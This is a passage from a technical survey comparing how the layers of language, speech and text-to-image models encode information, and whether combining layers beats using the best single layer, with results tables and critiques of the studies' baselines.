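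The finer details are uncertain, because the study used only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. With 16 categories, it could reliably detect only rank correlations of about 0.65 or more between models. Changing the preprocessing can also reorder the categories almost completely. Bouwens normally standardised the hidden states, and rank agreement with those results was only 0.29 for unprocessed hidden states and 0.10 for vectors scaled to equal length. A difference between two papers may therefore come from preprocessing rather than from their models. For this reason, Bouwens compares only early, middle and late phases.

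### The same pattern in speech

Audio models can be used to test whether these depth profiles depend on text. wav2vec 2.0 takes in a sound wave, hides parts of it and learns to pick out the true hidden segment from among wrong ones. Its transformer layers attend to the whole recording, and its task resembles BERT's masked-word prediction. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared its layers with acoustic features and with the speech sounds, identities and meanings of the spoken words. To measure meaning, they correlated the hidden states for each word with GloVe vectors, fixed word vectors learned from text.

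The lowest layers were closest to the sound. Speech sounds, word identity and word meaning followed in that order. Word meaning peaked at layers 7 to 8 of the 12-layer version and layers 14 to 16 of a 24-layer one, which is 58% to 67% of the way up in both. The upper layers then became more like the input again, as Voita and colleagues had found in their masked-word model.

In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, information about speech sounds dipped in the middle layers, where information about words was highest. A model of the same size trained on 960 hours had no such dip, so the larger dataset probably caused it.

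Pasad and colleagues also tested whether the top layers were too specialised to be useful for another task. Before fine-tuning the 12-layer model to transcribe speech, they reset its last one to three layers to random weights. This lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% with ten minutes of transcribed speech, but only from 11.3% to 10.9% with ten hours. When labelled data was scarce, random weights were a better starting point for the top layers than the pretrained ones.

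### How well has each factor been isolated?

*Later training* is the easiest factor to isolate, because researchers can compare the same network before and after it. Fine-tuning changed the top layers most in BERT, ELECTRA and wav2vec 2.0, but it changed XLNet much more broadly. The contrast between the BERT-based and Mistral-based embedding models suggests that the size of the effect depends on the model and the type of training.

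In Voita and colleagues' controlled experiment, changing the *training objective* altered the hidden states far more than changing the random seed did. The next-word model differs from the other two in more than its objective, because it also needs a causal mask. The masked-word and translation models both attend to the whole sentence, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the objective. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the vectors less than the one before, whereas the masked-word model had a second phase of change as it rebuilt the words.

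Even in a controlled experiment, an effect that seems to come from the training objective can come from another detail of training. Voita and colleagues found that rare words had an unusually strong influence on other words in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-word model, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word model. When they retrained the first two models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, this extreme influence disappeared. The difference came from corrupting the input, which is possible with any objective.

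An objective can also change a model's depth profile without much effect on its best score. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT on the same text with five different objectives. One model predicted only the first letter of each masked word. Another predicted a number from 0 to 4 calculated from the word's character codes, a task with no obvious linguistic content. On most of nine probing tasks, these models' best layers scored close to those of ordinary BERT. In identifying whether the object of a sentence is singular or plural, the first-letter model scored 86.4% and the character-code model 84.7%, against 83.8% for ordinary BERT. A model trained on random labels scored only 70.3%.

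Alajrami and Aletras suggest that training data and model size may matter more than the objective. Their results give limited support to the claim about size. Ordinary masked-word models with 12, 8 and 4 layers scored 83.8%, 83.7% and 83.5% on the same task, although the smaller ones did worse at detecting swapped words.

*The attention mask* is easy to change in a trained model. *LLM2Vec* (2024) removed the causal mask from several decoders without further training. The hidden states of Llama 2 7B changed greatly at almost every layer, while those of Mistral 7B hardly changed. The paper's speculative explanation is that Mistral was pretrained with some bidirectional attention. If so, Mistral, which many bidirectional embedding models are built on, is a poor model for testing the effect of the mask.

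Letting a decoder see later words doesn't always improve its representations. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports that switching to bidirectional attention lowered average scores on 30 embedding datasets for most decoders, with Mistral 7B as the exception. In tests of word meaning on Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* found that removing the mask that hides later words could make the vectors represent the preceding context less well. Training the model to give similar texts similar vectors then improved most results, though not the prediction of human ratings of words. These experiments removed the mask from models trained with it, so a model trained without one from the start might give different results.

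*Size* usually changes along with depth, data or both. Judging by the speech models, word meaning can stay at the same relative depth when the number of layers doubles. However, the curvature peak moves from 0.38 in GPT-2 to 0.89 in GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many layers. These are different measures, so the results don't conflict, but they rule out a simple rule for converting layer numbers from a small model to a large one.

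The effect of *initialisation* is the least well isolated. Dream inherited its profile from Qwen2.5, but no one has trained the same model from random weights for comparison. Voita and colleagues' comparison of random seeds is a narrower test, because two sets of random weights differ far less from each other than from the weights of a trained decoder.

Better-matched models now exist. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) trained models with the same architecture and size on the same amount of data, using either masked-word or next-word prediction. For a model trained from scratch, next-word prediction followed by masked-word prediction was a data-efficient way to get good text representations. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, along with encoders made from its decoders and decoders made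 from its encoders. Running the same probes on every layer of these models, at several sizes, would help separate the effects of the starting weights from those of the later objective. The attention mask and the objective would still change together, so separating their effects would take more models.

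## How are layers combined, and does it beat using one layer?

Trained combinations of layers usually beat a base model's last layer, but it is less clear whether they beat its best single layer. Few studies make that comparison, and simple averages and scalar mixes often do worse than the best single layer. A single intermediate layer often beats the last layer, so a combination that includes intermediate layers can beat it too without gaining anything from combining them.

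### Concatenation and averaging

The simplest way to keep the information from several layers is to concatenate their hidden states, which means joining them end to end. For the last four layers of a model with $L$ blocks, the result is

$$c = [\,h_{L-3};\; h_{L-2};\; h_{L-1};\; h_L\,]$$

Concatenation itself has no trained parameters, but it makes the classifier on top larger. With ten labels and BERT-base's vectors of 768 numbers, a linear classifier has 7,690 parameters on one layer and 30,730 on four. A search index of the four-layer vectors would also need four times the storage. The advantage is that the classifier has separate weights for each layer, so a given dimension can mean different things in different layers.

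Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019) tested this in the paper that introduced BERT. They froze BERT-base, passed its hidden states to a small recurrent network, and trained that network to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were:

| Input to the tagger | F1 on development data |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 91.0 |
| Last layer | 94.9 |
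| Second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Weighted sum of all 12 layers | 95.5 |
| Weighted sum of the last four layers | 95.9 |
| Last four layers concatenated | 96.1 |

Concatenation beat the last layer by 1.2 points but the second-to-last layer by only 0.5. The paper doesn't report individual scores for layers 1 to 10, so the best single layer may have come even closer to concatenation. Using more layers didn't always help, since the weighted sum of all 12 scored slightly lower than the second-to-last layer alone.

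Uniform averaging keeps the vector at its original size and also has no parameters:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell \in S} h_\ell$$

where $S$ is a set of $K$ layers. It assumes that a dimension means the same thing in every layer of the set. For neighbouring layers this is reasonable, because each block only adds to the residual stream. Writing $\Delta_\ell$ for everything that block $\ell$ adds, the average of the last four layers in a decoder with 32 blocks is

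$$\frac{h_{29}+h_{30}+h_{31}+h_{32}}{4} = h_{29} + \tfrac34\Delta_{30} + \tfrac12\Delta_{31} + \tfrac14\Delta_{32}$$

The average is therefore layer 29 plus part of what each of the last three blocks adds, with a smaller share from each successive block. If those blocks mostly prepare the next-word prediction, averaging can help by weakening their contribution. Using layer 29 alone might help just as much.

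Normalised averaging first applies layer normalisation (LN) to each hidden state, which subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\bar h_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell \in S} \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

This version has no trained parameters if LN has none. Using it means assuming that all the chosen layers should have equal influence, whereas plain averaging gives more influence to layers with longer vectors. Some text-to-image models use this version for their text input.

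### The scalar mix, and a worked example

The scalar mix from ELMo replaces the equal weights with learned ones, giving $\gamma\sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell$. For a model with 32 blocks, it has 34 parameters, one weight for each of the 33 layers (counting layer 0) plus the scale $\gamma$. After training, the weights are the same for every token in every text.

With a linear classifier on top, the scalar mix is a restricted form of concatenation. A classifier on concatenated layers computes $\sum_\ell W_\ell h_\ell$, with a separate matrix for each layer. A classifier on a scalar mix computes $\sum_\ell (s_\ell W) h_\ell$, so all layers share one matrix and differ only in the scalar weight $s_\ell$. What block $k$ adds to the residual stream is present in layer $k$ and every later layer, so its total weight in the mix is $s_k + s_{k+1} + \dots + s_L$. This sum can only shrink as $k$ grows, so a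 scalar mix can give late additions less weight than early ones, but not more. Concatenation allows both, because the classifier can subtract one layer from another.

Suppose that a token has the following hidden states at three layers of a model, with two dimensions each:

$$h_1 = (0, 1), \qquad h_2 = (3, 4), \qquad h_3 = (40, 0)$$

Their lengths are 1, 5 and 40. They point at 90, 53 and 0 degrees from the horizontal axis. The plain average is $(43/3,\ 5/3) \approx (14.3,\ 1.7)$, which points at 7 degrees, almost the same direction as layer 3.

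Dividing each vector by its length gives the layers equal influence. The vectors become $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$, and their average, $(0.53,\ 0.60)$, points at 48 degrees. Full layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean, isn't useful in this example because with two numbers it preserves only which is larger, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ would both become $(-1, 1)$. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, subtracting the mean removes only one of the 4,096 dimensions. RMS normalisation, which Llama models use, skips the subtraction and gives the same directions as dividing by length.

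For the scalar mix, suppose training gives $w = (2, 1, 0)$. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so layer 1 gets the most weight.

| Method | Combined vector | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (14.3, 1.7) | 7° |
| Average after dividing by length | (0.53, 0.60) | 48° |
| Scalar mix of the raw vectors | (4.34, 1.64) | 21° |
| Scalar mix after dividing by length | (0.24, 0.86) | 75° |

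Even with a weight of 0.09, layer 3 supplies most of the mix when the vectors keep their original lengths.

### Weights that change with the input

A scalar mix can't favour a middle layer for one sentence and a late layer for another. Mixing weights computed separately for each text can. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, used a small network (MLP) that takes the pooled vector $P(H_L(x))$ from the last layer and produces weights for the last four layers:

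$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(P(H_L(x)))\big)$$

Even a single linear map from 768 numbers to four weights would need 3,076 parameters, compared with four for fixed weights. The method assumes that the last layer contains enough information to decide which layers are useful for the text.

Depth-wise attention, or DWAtt, comes from ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab (2024). It applies attention across the layers instead of across the tokens. In outline, it computes a query $q$ from the last layer, compares this with a key $k_\ell$ for each layer, and adds up transformed versions $v_\ell$ of the hidden states:

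$$\beta_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}_\ell(q \cdot k_\ell), \qquad z = \sum_\ell \beta_\ell\, v_\ell(h_\ell)$$

DWAtt has a separate transformation for each layer, so it doesn't require dimensions to match across layers. However, these transformations add many parameters. For Llama 3 8B, DWAtt has 571 million trained parameters at full width, or 3.3 million if a projection first reduces every layer's vector to 256 numbers.

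Tang and Yang (2024), in *Pooling and Attention*, trained a similar component as part of an embedding model. Their multi-layer trainable pooling feeds the hidden states of all layers into a cross-attention network, which is trained together with the language model. They compared pooling methods using the same base model and training data, and multi-layer pooling did significantly better than the alternatives on similarity and retrieval. But the alternatives all pooled only the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether one earlier layer would have been enough.

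The newest method in this group passes information between the layers before combining them. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, treat each layer of a frozen model as a node in a graph:

1. They average the token vectors at each layer, which gives one vector per layer.
2. Each node collects messages from the nodes it is connected to. If $N(v)$ are the neighbours of node $v$, its message is $m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u)$.
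3. Each node updates its vector to $U(h_v, m_v)$. $M$ and $U$ are small trained networks.
4. After one or two rounds, they average or sum the nodes and pass the result to a classifier.

In the simplest version, every layer is connected to every other. A sparser version, the Cayley-Encoder, connects each node to four others in a pattern from group theory that keeps any two nodes only a few steps apart. These graphs come only in fixed sizes, so the 27 layer vectors of Gemma 2 2B go into a graph of 48 nodes. The 21 spare nodes start as zeros and only relay messages. For Llama 3 8B, both versions have about 1.18 million trainable parameters.

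The method assigns layers to nodes at random, so it does not use their order. Adding a learned marker for each layer's depth lowered accuracy in most of the classification tests.

### When averaging damages a finished encoder

Mohr and colleagues compared fixed, learned and input-dependent weights on the same encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. This 12-layer embedding model had already been trained on about a billion sentence pairs. The main task was to find a term's dictionary definition, scored by how often the right definition was among the top ten results (Recall@10). They tested the encoder as it was and after further training on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions:

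| Text vector | Encoder | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | frozen | 0.552 |
| Equal average of the last four layers | frozen | 0.392 |
| Last layer | further trained | 0.654 |
| Learned weights on the last four layers | further trained | 0.651 |
| Weights computed for each input | further trained | 0.659 |

In this encoder, the last layer performed best of the layers measured (5 to 12), so it is the right baseline. Averaging the frozen layers gave much worse results, probably because of anisotropy. Random texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 to 0.50 in layers 5 to 11 but only about 0.15 in the last layer, so mixing in the earlier layers made unrelated texts look more alike.

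After further training, the choice of method hardly mattered. The input-dependent weights were ahead by 0.005, but Mohr and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed and warn that differences this small may not be stable. A variant that trained each of the last four layers to produce good vectors on its own scored 0.649.

They also use a theorem to explain why the method makes so little difference. If every layer's vector lies within a distance $\gamma$ of the last layer's vector, then any two weighted averages of the layers lie within $2\gamma$ of each other, because the absolute differences between two sets of weights add up to at most 2. The algebra is correct, but the condition doesn't follow from useful information being concentrated in the last layer. If the other layers hold less of it, they may well be far from the last one. The frozen encoder's drop from 0.552 to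 0.392 suggests that they were. A simpler explanation is that the encoder learned to produce good vectors through whichever combination it was trained with.

Developers of embedding models have mostly kept to the last layer. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the pooling methods of several dozen released models. The methods differ in how they combine tokens: some take the first token, some the last, some the average, and one family uses a trained pooling layer. The survey discusses combining several layers as an option but describes the last layer as the usual source. Using the last layer is a sensible default if training can move the relevant information there. A base model has had no such training, so it has more to gain from its other layers.

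### Networks over the layers of a frozen model

Ulanovski and colleagues report the largest gains from combining layers, and their baselines include the best single layer. They tested Pythia 410M, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on five classification tasks, such as recognising what a bank customer wants or the emotion in a message. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, the accuracies were:

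| Method | Layers used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | one | 55.2 |
| Best single layer | one | 62.7 |
| Scalar mix | all | 56.0 |
| MLP on the last layer | one | 79.8 |
| Network with no messages between layers | all | 82.1 |
| DWAtt with projection | all | 82.8 |
| Graph, every layer connected | all | 87.7 |
| Cayley-Encoder | all | 87.9 |

The Cayley-Encoder scores 25 points higher than the best single layer. But an MLP trained on the last layer alone also scores about 25 points higher than the plain last layer, so much of the Cayley-Encoder's advantage could come from training a network rather than from combining layers.

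The MLP and the Cayley-Encoder have almost the same number of parameters, so the 8-point gap between them is a better estimate of what the other layers contribute. But the MLP used the last layer, and without a trained network, the best single layer scored 7.5 points higher than the last one. An MLP on the best layer might therefore close a good part of the gap. Ulanovski and colleagues didn't test one, so their results don't establish that combining layers is necessary.

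The scalar mix performed worse than the best single layer in all 20 combinations. It could have nearly matched that layer by giving it almost all the weight, so training evidently didn't find those weights. Differences in vector length may have made them harder to find, as in the example with three layers.

Sentence similarity provides a more direct comparison, because a single layer can do this task without a classifier. Each method gives two sentences a cosine similarity, and the score is the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The researchers trained the combinations on one dataset and tested them on that dataset's test set and seven other datasets. The averages over all eight were:

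| Model | Last layer | Scalar mix | Best single layer | Cayley-Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 49.3 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.6 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.5 | 53.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.2 | 48.9 | 59.3 | 62.6 |

For every model, the scalar mix beats the last layer but loses to the best single layer by 5.7 to 10.4 points. Comparing it only with the last layer could therefore suggest that combining layers helps.

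The Cayley-Encoder beats the best single layer for three of the four models, even though the single-layer baseline could use a different layer for each dataset. This is the strongest evidence here that combining layers can help. But unlike the baseline, the Cayley-Encoder was trained on rated sentence pairs. Training an MLP on the last layer with the same data did not consistently improve results, which suggests that training isn't the whole explanation.

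The training didn't carry over to every kind of text. On BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentences, the best single layer beat the Cayley-Encoder for all four models, by 72.8 to 55.3 in Llama 3 8B. A well-chosen single layer may be a safer source of vectors for a specialised field when there are no rated sentence pairs from that field to train on.

DWAtt's results depended heavily on the projection. Without it, DWAtt scored 66.1 on similarity for Llama 3 8B, slightly more than the Cayley-Encoder, but used 484 times as many parameters. On classification, DWAtt did worse without the projection for all four models, probably because it overfitted.

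An attribution method gave all of Gemma's layers roughly equal importance, and Ulanovski and colleagues argue from this that the layers hold complementary information. Mostly redundant layers would also produce this result, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and a network that averages them gains little by relying on one more than the next. Shuffling the layers among the nodes of a trained Cayley-Encoder barely changed its accuracy, which fits either explanation. Removing groups of layers and retraining would be a better test.

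The exact graph seems to matter more for similarity than for classification. The Cayley graph beat a random graph with the same number of connections in 22 of 24 similarity comparisons, but in only 9 of 15 classification comparisons.

Two other results help in judging the gains from combining layers. In Gemma 2 2B, keeping the individual tokens as separate nodes instead of averaging them first raised the Cayley-Encoder's accuracy on the emotion task from 69.6% to 89.7%, so averaging had discarded a lot of information useful for that task. At least one of the researchers' networks also beat LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights inside the language model, in 13 of 15 classification comparisons. The LoRA baseline looks weak, though. On the bank-customer task, Gemma reached 56.8% with LoRA, below the 62.2% from the frozen model's last layer.

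### Attention values instead of hidden states

A text vector doesn't have to come from hidden states. The method in *LLM-based Embeddings* uses attention's value vectors instead, $v_{n,\ell} = \mathrm{LN}(h_{n,\ell-1})\,W_V^\ell$ for the token at position $n$, and averages them over all $N$ tokens and a chosen set of layers $S$:

$$V = \frac{1}{|S|\,N}\sum_{\ell \in S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_{n,\ell}$$

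The method has no trained parameters. The layers still have to be selected, and the experiments did this on separate data, which led to layers 20 to 27 for Llama 2 7B and five layers between 26 and 31 for Qwen3 8B. The average scores on 14 MTEB tasks, all without a prompt, were:

| Text vector | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, last token | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| Last layer, average giving later tokens more weight | 40.46 | 28.03 |
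| Hidden states averaged over the selected layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Attention values averaged over the same layers | 52.25 | 51.59 |

For Qwen3, the value vectors are also only a quarter as long as the hidden states, with 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096.

On SciFact, a retrieval task where systems find evidence for scientific claims, Llama 2's averaged hidden states scored 0.26 out of 100 and its averaged attention value vectors scored 54.58. This gap may reflect how the vectors were pooled more than how much meaning they carry. A score so close to zero suggests that the pooled hidden states had become nearly useless for comparison, possibly because the average included the opening token's very long vector. Value vectors avoid this problem because the model normalises each hidden state before computing them. Leaving out the opening token or normalising the hidden states before averaging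 would test this explanation.

The hidden-state baseline was also at a disadvantage because it used layers selected for their value vectors, and the main results don't include the best single layer of hidden states. The size of the real advantage over hidden states is therefore uncertain.

Selecting layers made a modest difference to the scores of the attention values themselves. In Llama 2, the layers between 50% and 85% of depth scored 51.81, compared with 50.07 for all the layers and 49.42 for the last 15%.

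A related method prompts the model for the sentence's meaning in one word and averages what attention adds at the final token over the selected layers. Compared with using that token's last-layer hidden state under the same prompt, this raised the average from 43.55 to 52.51 for Llama 2 and from 41.77 to 56.83 for Qwen3. The baseline was again the last layer, although *ReverseEOL* found that the second-to-last layer works better with such prompts.

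Attention values lose most of their advantage once a model has been trained for embeddings. Llama 2 scored 62.14 when fine-tuned on its value vectors and 61.28 when fine-tuned on its last layer, but Qwen3 scored 60.79 with value vectors and 61.42 with the last layer. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is already trained for embeddings, the value vectors scored 70.89 and the normal output scored 72.97. Developers who plan to train an embedding model therefore have little reason to switch to attention values, but those using a base model without further training may have more reason to.

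### Probes that read every layer

Some probes avoid choosing a layer by taking all of them as input. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, predicted how many tokens a model still had to write before the end of its answer. At position $t$, their linear probe computes

$$\hat r_t = b + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}$$

which is a linear regression on the concatenated hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, the input has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers, so the probe has 135,169 parameters.

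On GSM8K, the probe's predictions for Llama were off by 36.6 tokens on average, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median. A stronger baseline, which predicted the total length once from the end of the prompt and then counted down, was off by 44.0. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the median in all of them and beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of them. The hidden states during the answer therefore often contain information about its length that a linear probe could not extract at the end of the prompt.

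Merzouk and colleagues did not report a comparison with a single-layer probe in these tests, so the results give no reason to think that all 33 layers are necessary. In a steering experiment, they took the probe's weights for one layer, scaled them up or down, and added them to that layer's hidden states while the model wrote. At layer 24, this changed the average length of Llama's answers smoothly from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. At layers 8 and 16, the effects were irregular, and some settings made the text much less natural. Layer 24 may therefore be a good place to test a single-layer probe, but the experiment had no control with a random direction, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's weights.

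Detectors of false statements also use many layers. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) trains one to recognise hallucinated answers from 32 layers of Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B. The detector summarises each layer's hidden states by statistics such as their length, spread and most extreme values, then multiplies each layer's statistics by a learned weight, as in a scalar mix. It passes the sequence of layers through a small transformer and combines the output with an ensemble of classifiers.

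The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance, in percent, that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one:

| Version of the detector | Mistral 7B, HaluEval | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.43 | 98.26 |
| Final layer only | 93.28 | 93.04 |
| Without the multi-scale attention module | 91.45 | 91.33 |
| Without the stacking step that feeds the ensemble | 88.67 | 88.19 |

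Using only the final layer lowered performance by about five points. Alvi and colleagues conclude that changes in hidden states across layers carry information about truthfulness that the final state loses. The comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that a single intermediate layer works better than the final one. Removing other parts of the detector hurt performance more than removing the other layers did.

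The TriviaQA scores may also partly reflect differences in style or length rather than truthfulness. The correct answers were the dataset's reference answers, while a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the false ones. Testing the detector on correct and false answers written by the same model would avoid this problem.

### A translation metric built on a scalar mix

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used machine translation metric that predicts human quality ratings from the source text, the translation and a reference translation. Its encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, was pretrained on text in about 100 languages. For each token, COMET computes a scalar mix over the encoder's layers. It then averages the token vectors in each text and passes the products and differences of these averages to a small network that outputs the rating. Each training step sets the weights of some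 randomly chosen layers to zero so that the mix doesn't rely too much on any one layer.

Rei and colleagues chose the mix because earlier work on BERTScore had found that the last layer often matches human ratings less well than other layers. BERTScore is a metric that compares the token vectors of a translation and a reference. Its developers used human ratings from an earlier evaluation to choose one layer for each encoder.

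COMET's strong results are only weak evidence that a scalar mix is better than the best single layer, because COMET also differs from BERTScore in other ways. COMET is trained on human ratings and fine-tunes its encoder, while BERTScore does neither. A fair test would be to train COMET twice, once with the mix and once with the best single layer. The two versions could well perform alike after fine-tuning, as happened with Mohr and colleagues' encoder.

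*CometKiwi* (2022), a later COMET model that rates translations without a reference, moves partway towards selecting layers. It replaces the softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can give a layer a weight of exactly zero. Training can then drop layers that don't help, so the number of layers used doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

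## How do text-to-image models use the layers of a language model?

A text-to-image model consists of a text encoder, often a frozen language model, and a generator that produces the image. Most generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually remove it over several dozen steps, guided by the prompt. The text encoder produces one vector for each token of the prompt, and in many designs these vectors enter the generator's blocks through cross-attention. Cross-attention is a form of attention in which the queries come from patches of the image and the keys and values come from the text.

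A text-to-image generator adapts during training to the text vectors it receives. Researchers can therefore compare layers by training the same generator several times, changing only the layer that supplies the vectors, and comparing the pictures. The generator uses every token's vector, so the result doesn't depend on a pooling method.

### One layer or an average of all layers

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained 27 models this way with 12 text encoders. All the models used the generator design of Stable Diffusion 2, with about 870 million parameters, and learned from the same 46 million captioned images. Each took about a week to train on 32 GPUs. The researchers generated pictures for the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, which tests skills such as counting and negation, and used GPT-4o to rate how well each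 picture matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows three of the encoders. T5-XXL is the encoder half of an encoder-decoder model, Mistral 7B is a base decoder, and bge-Gemma2 is an embedding model built on a decoder.

| Text vectors | T5-XXL | Mistral 7B | bge-Gemma2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | not tested | 0.375 | not tested |
| Layer 15 | not tested | 0.725 | not tested |
| Second-to-last layer | not tested | 0.710 | not tested |
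| Last layer | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.737 |
| Average of all layers | not tested | 0.731 | 0.774 |
| Normalised average of all layers | 0.747 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

Mistral did worse than T5 when the image generator used Mistral's last layer, but better when it used the normalised average of Mistral's layers. Normalised averaging raised the scores of all seven decoders tested both ways, by 0.04 to 0.17. Mistral gained most on prompts that require telling similar things apart, where its score rose from 0.526 to 0.706.

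Using layer 15 alone instead of the last layer raised Mistral's score by 0.050, just over half of the overall gain. Normalised averaging added another 0.044. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single layer is enough, but they tried only four layers of one model, and another middle layer might have scored higher. They also don't report a normalised version of layer 15, so normalisation may account for part of the 0.044.

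Repeating the scoring changed the results by at most 0.004, but this doesn't include variation between training runs. The differences were smaller with an older scoring model. Mistral's normalised average (0.799) still scored higher than layer 15 (0.783), but bge-Gemma2's plain average (0.809) scored higher than its normalised one (0.801). The evidence that averaging helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that normalising first helps.

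Layer 0 did badly because in Mistral, as in Llama 2, it contains no information about word order, so the generator can't distinguish "a red dog and a white cat" from "a white dog and a red cat".

T5 gained only 0.006 from normalised averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that T5's later layers build on the earlier ones, while a decoder-only model's later layers specialise in predicting the next token. T5's design supports this, because during pretraining its decoder takes in the encoder's last layer through cross-attention, just as an image generator does. Pretraining has therefore already prepared that layer for this use.

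However, UMT5-XXL, a multilingual version of T5, did gain from averaging its layers in a different test. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TED-6K, a text-only benchmark that compares encoders without training a generator for each one. Each of its 6,641 items has a detailed caption, one true statement about it and several false ones. A small trained network condenses the encoder's token vectors into one vector per text, and an item counts as correct if the true statement's vector is the closest to the caption's. UMT5-XXL scored 44.6% with its last layer and 51.4% with the normalised average.

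Normalised averaging beat both the last and the second-to-last layer in 17 of the 18 existing encoders tested. The second-to-last layer beat the last in 11 of them, lost in six and tied in one, so it is not a reliably better default. But only the averages were normalised before entering the small network, not the single layers, so differences in scale may explain some of the gains, including UMT5's.

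TED-6K scores nevertheless predict image results well. Across eight combinations of encoder and layers, their correlation with GenAI-Bench scores was 0.99, and it was still 0.96 without UMT5, the one extreme case. Training generators also directly confirmed the gain from averaging. Using the normalised average instead of the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL 7B raised the generator's GenAI-Bench score from 71.2 to 75.5 out of 100. For Qwen3-VL 8B in a video generator, the same change raised the score from 70.6 to 77.9.

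### Different layers for different generator blocks

Liu, Akhgari and colleagues (2024) gave each block of the *Playground v3* generator the hidden states of a different language-model layer, whereas averaging the layers gives every block the same text vectors. The generator has 24 billion parameters and copies the block structure of Llama 3 8B, so block 1 receives the hidden states of Llama's layer 1, block 2 those of layer 2, and so on through all 32. They had found searching for the best layers cumbersome, and they argue that a language model's knowledge is spread over all of them.

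The pairing assumes that an early generator block needs an early language layer. *Playground v3* reports strong results, but *Semantic Routing* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no controlled experiment shows how much the pairing contributes to them.

*Semantic Routing* provides a controlled test of giving blocks different text vectors. The text encoder was Qwen3-VL-4B, a decoder that also accepts images. The generator had 24 blocks and 2.2 billion parameters, and every version trained for 500,000 steps on about 30 million captioned images. The text vectors for block $d$ at denoising time $t$ were

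$$c_{t,d} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{t,d}^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

where the weights $\alpha$ are positive and sum to 1 over the layers. The versions differed only in how they set these weights:

| Weights on the layers | GenEval | GenAI-Bench | Visual style |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the second-to-last layer | 64.54 | 74.96 | 3.02 |
| Equal | 66.51 | 76.82 | 3.06 |
| One learned set | 64.77 | 76.31 | 3.05 |
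| Learned, varying with time | 63.41 | 76.20 | 2.97 |
| Learned, one set per block | 67.07 | 79.07 | 3.06 |
| Learned, varying with block and time | 66.05 | 77.44 | 3.06 |

GenEval and GenAI-Bench measure how well the pictures match the prompts, while the style score comes from a model that rates how they look.

Using a separate set of layer weights for each block of the generator gave the best results on both tests of prompt matching. The largest improvement was on counting, where the score was 64.6 with the second-to-last layer, 69.1 with equal weights and 74.6 with a separate set for each block. The text encoder has 36 blocks, so the 24 sets add fewer than 1,000 parameters, and a larger generator can't explain the improvement. Generating a picture with separate sets took about 8% longer than with the second-to-last layer.

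The advantage over equal weights is larger on GenAI-Bench (2.25 points) than on GenEval (0.56), and the paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs. Li, Guan and colleagues also normalised the single layer, which makes their comparison cleaner than Wang and colleagues'. But their only single-layer baseline was the second-to-last layer. In Mistral, layer 15 beat the second-to-last layer, so a middle layer of Qwen3-VL might have narrowed the gap.

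Playground v3 pairs text-encoder layers with generator blocks one to one, so its first block receives only the first layer and its last block receives only the last layer. The learned weights don't support the pairing at these two ends, because the first and last layers received almost no weight in any block. This evidence is only indirect, since the two generators have different designs.

Neighbouring blocks learned similar weights although nothing in training required this, which suggests that the weights reflect which layers are useful to each block. Within a set of weights, however, some layers had high weights while the layers next to them had low ones. As with BERT's mixing weights, the exact positions of these peaks mean little, because neighbouring layers are so similar.

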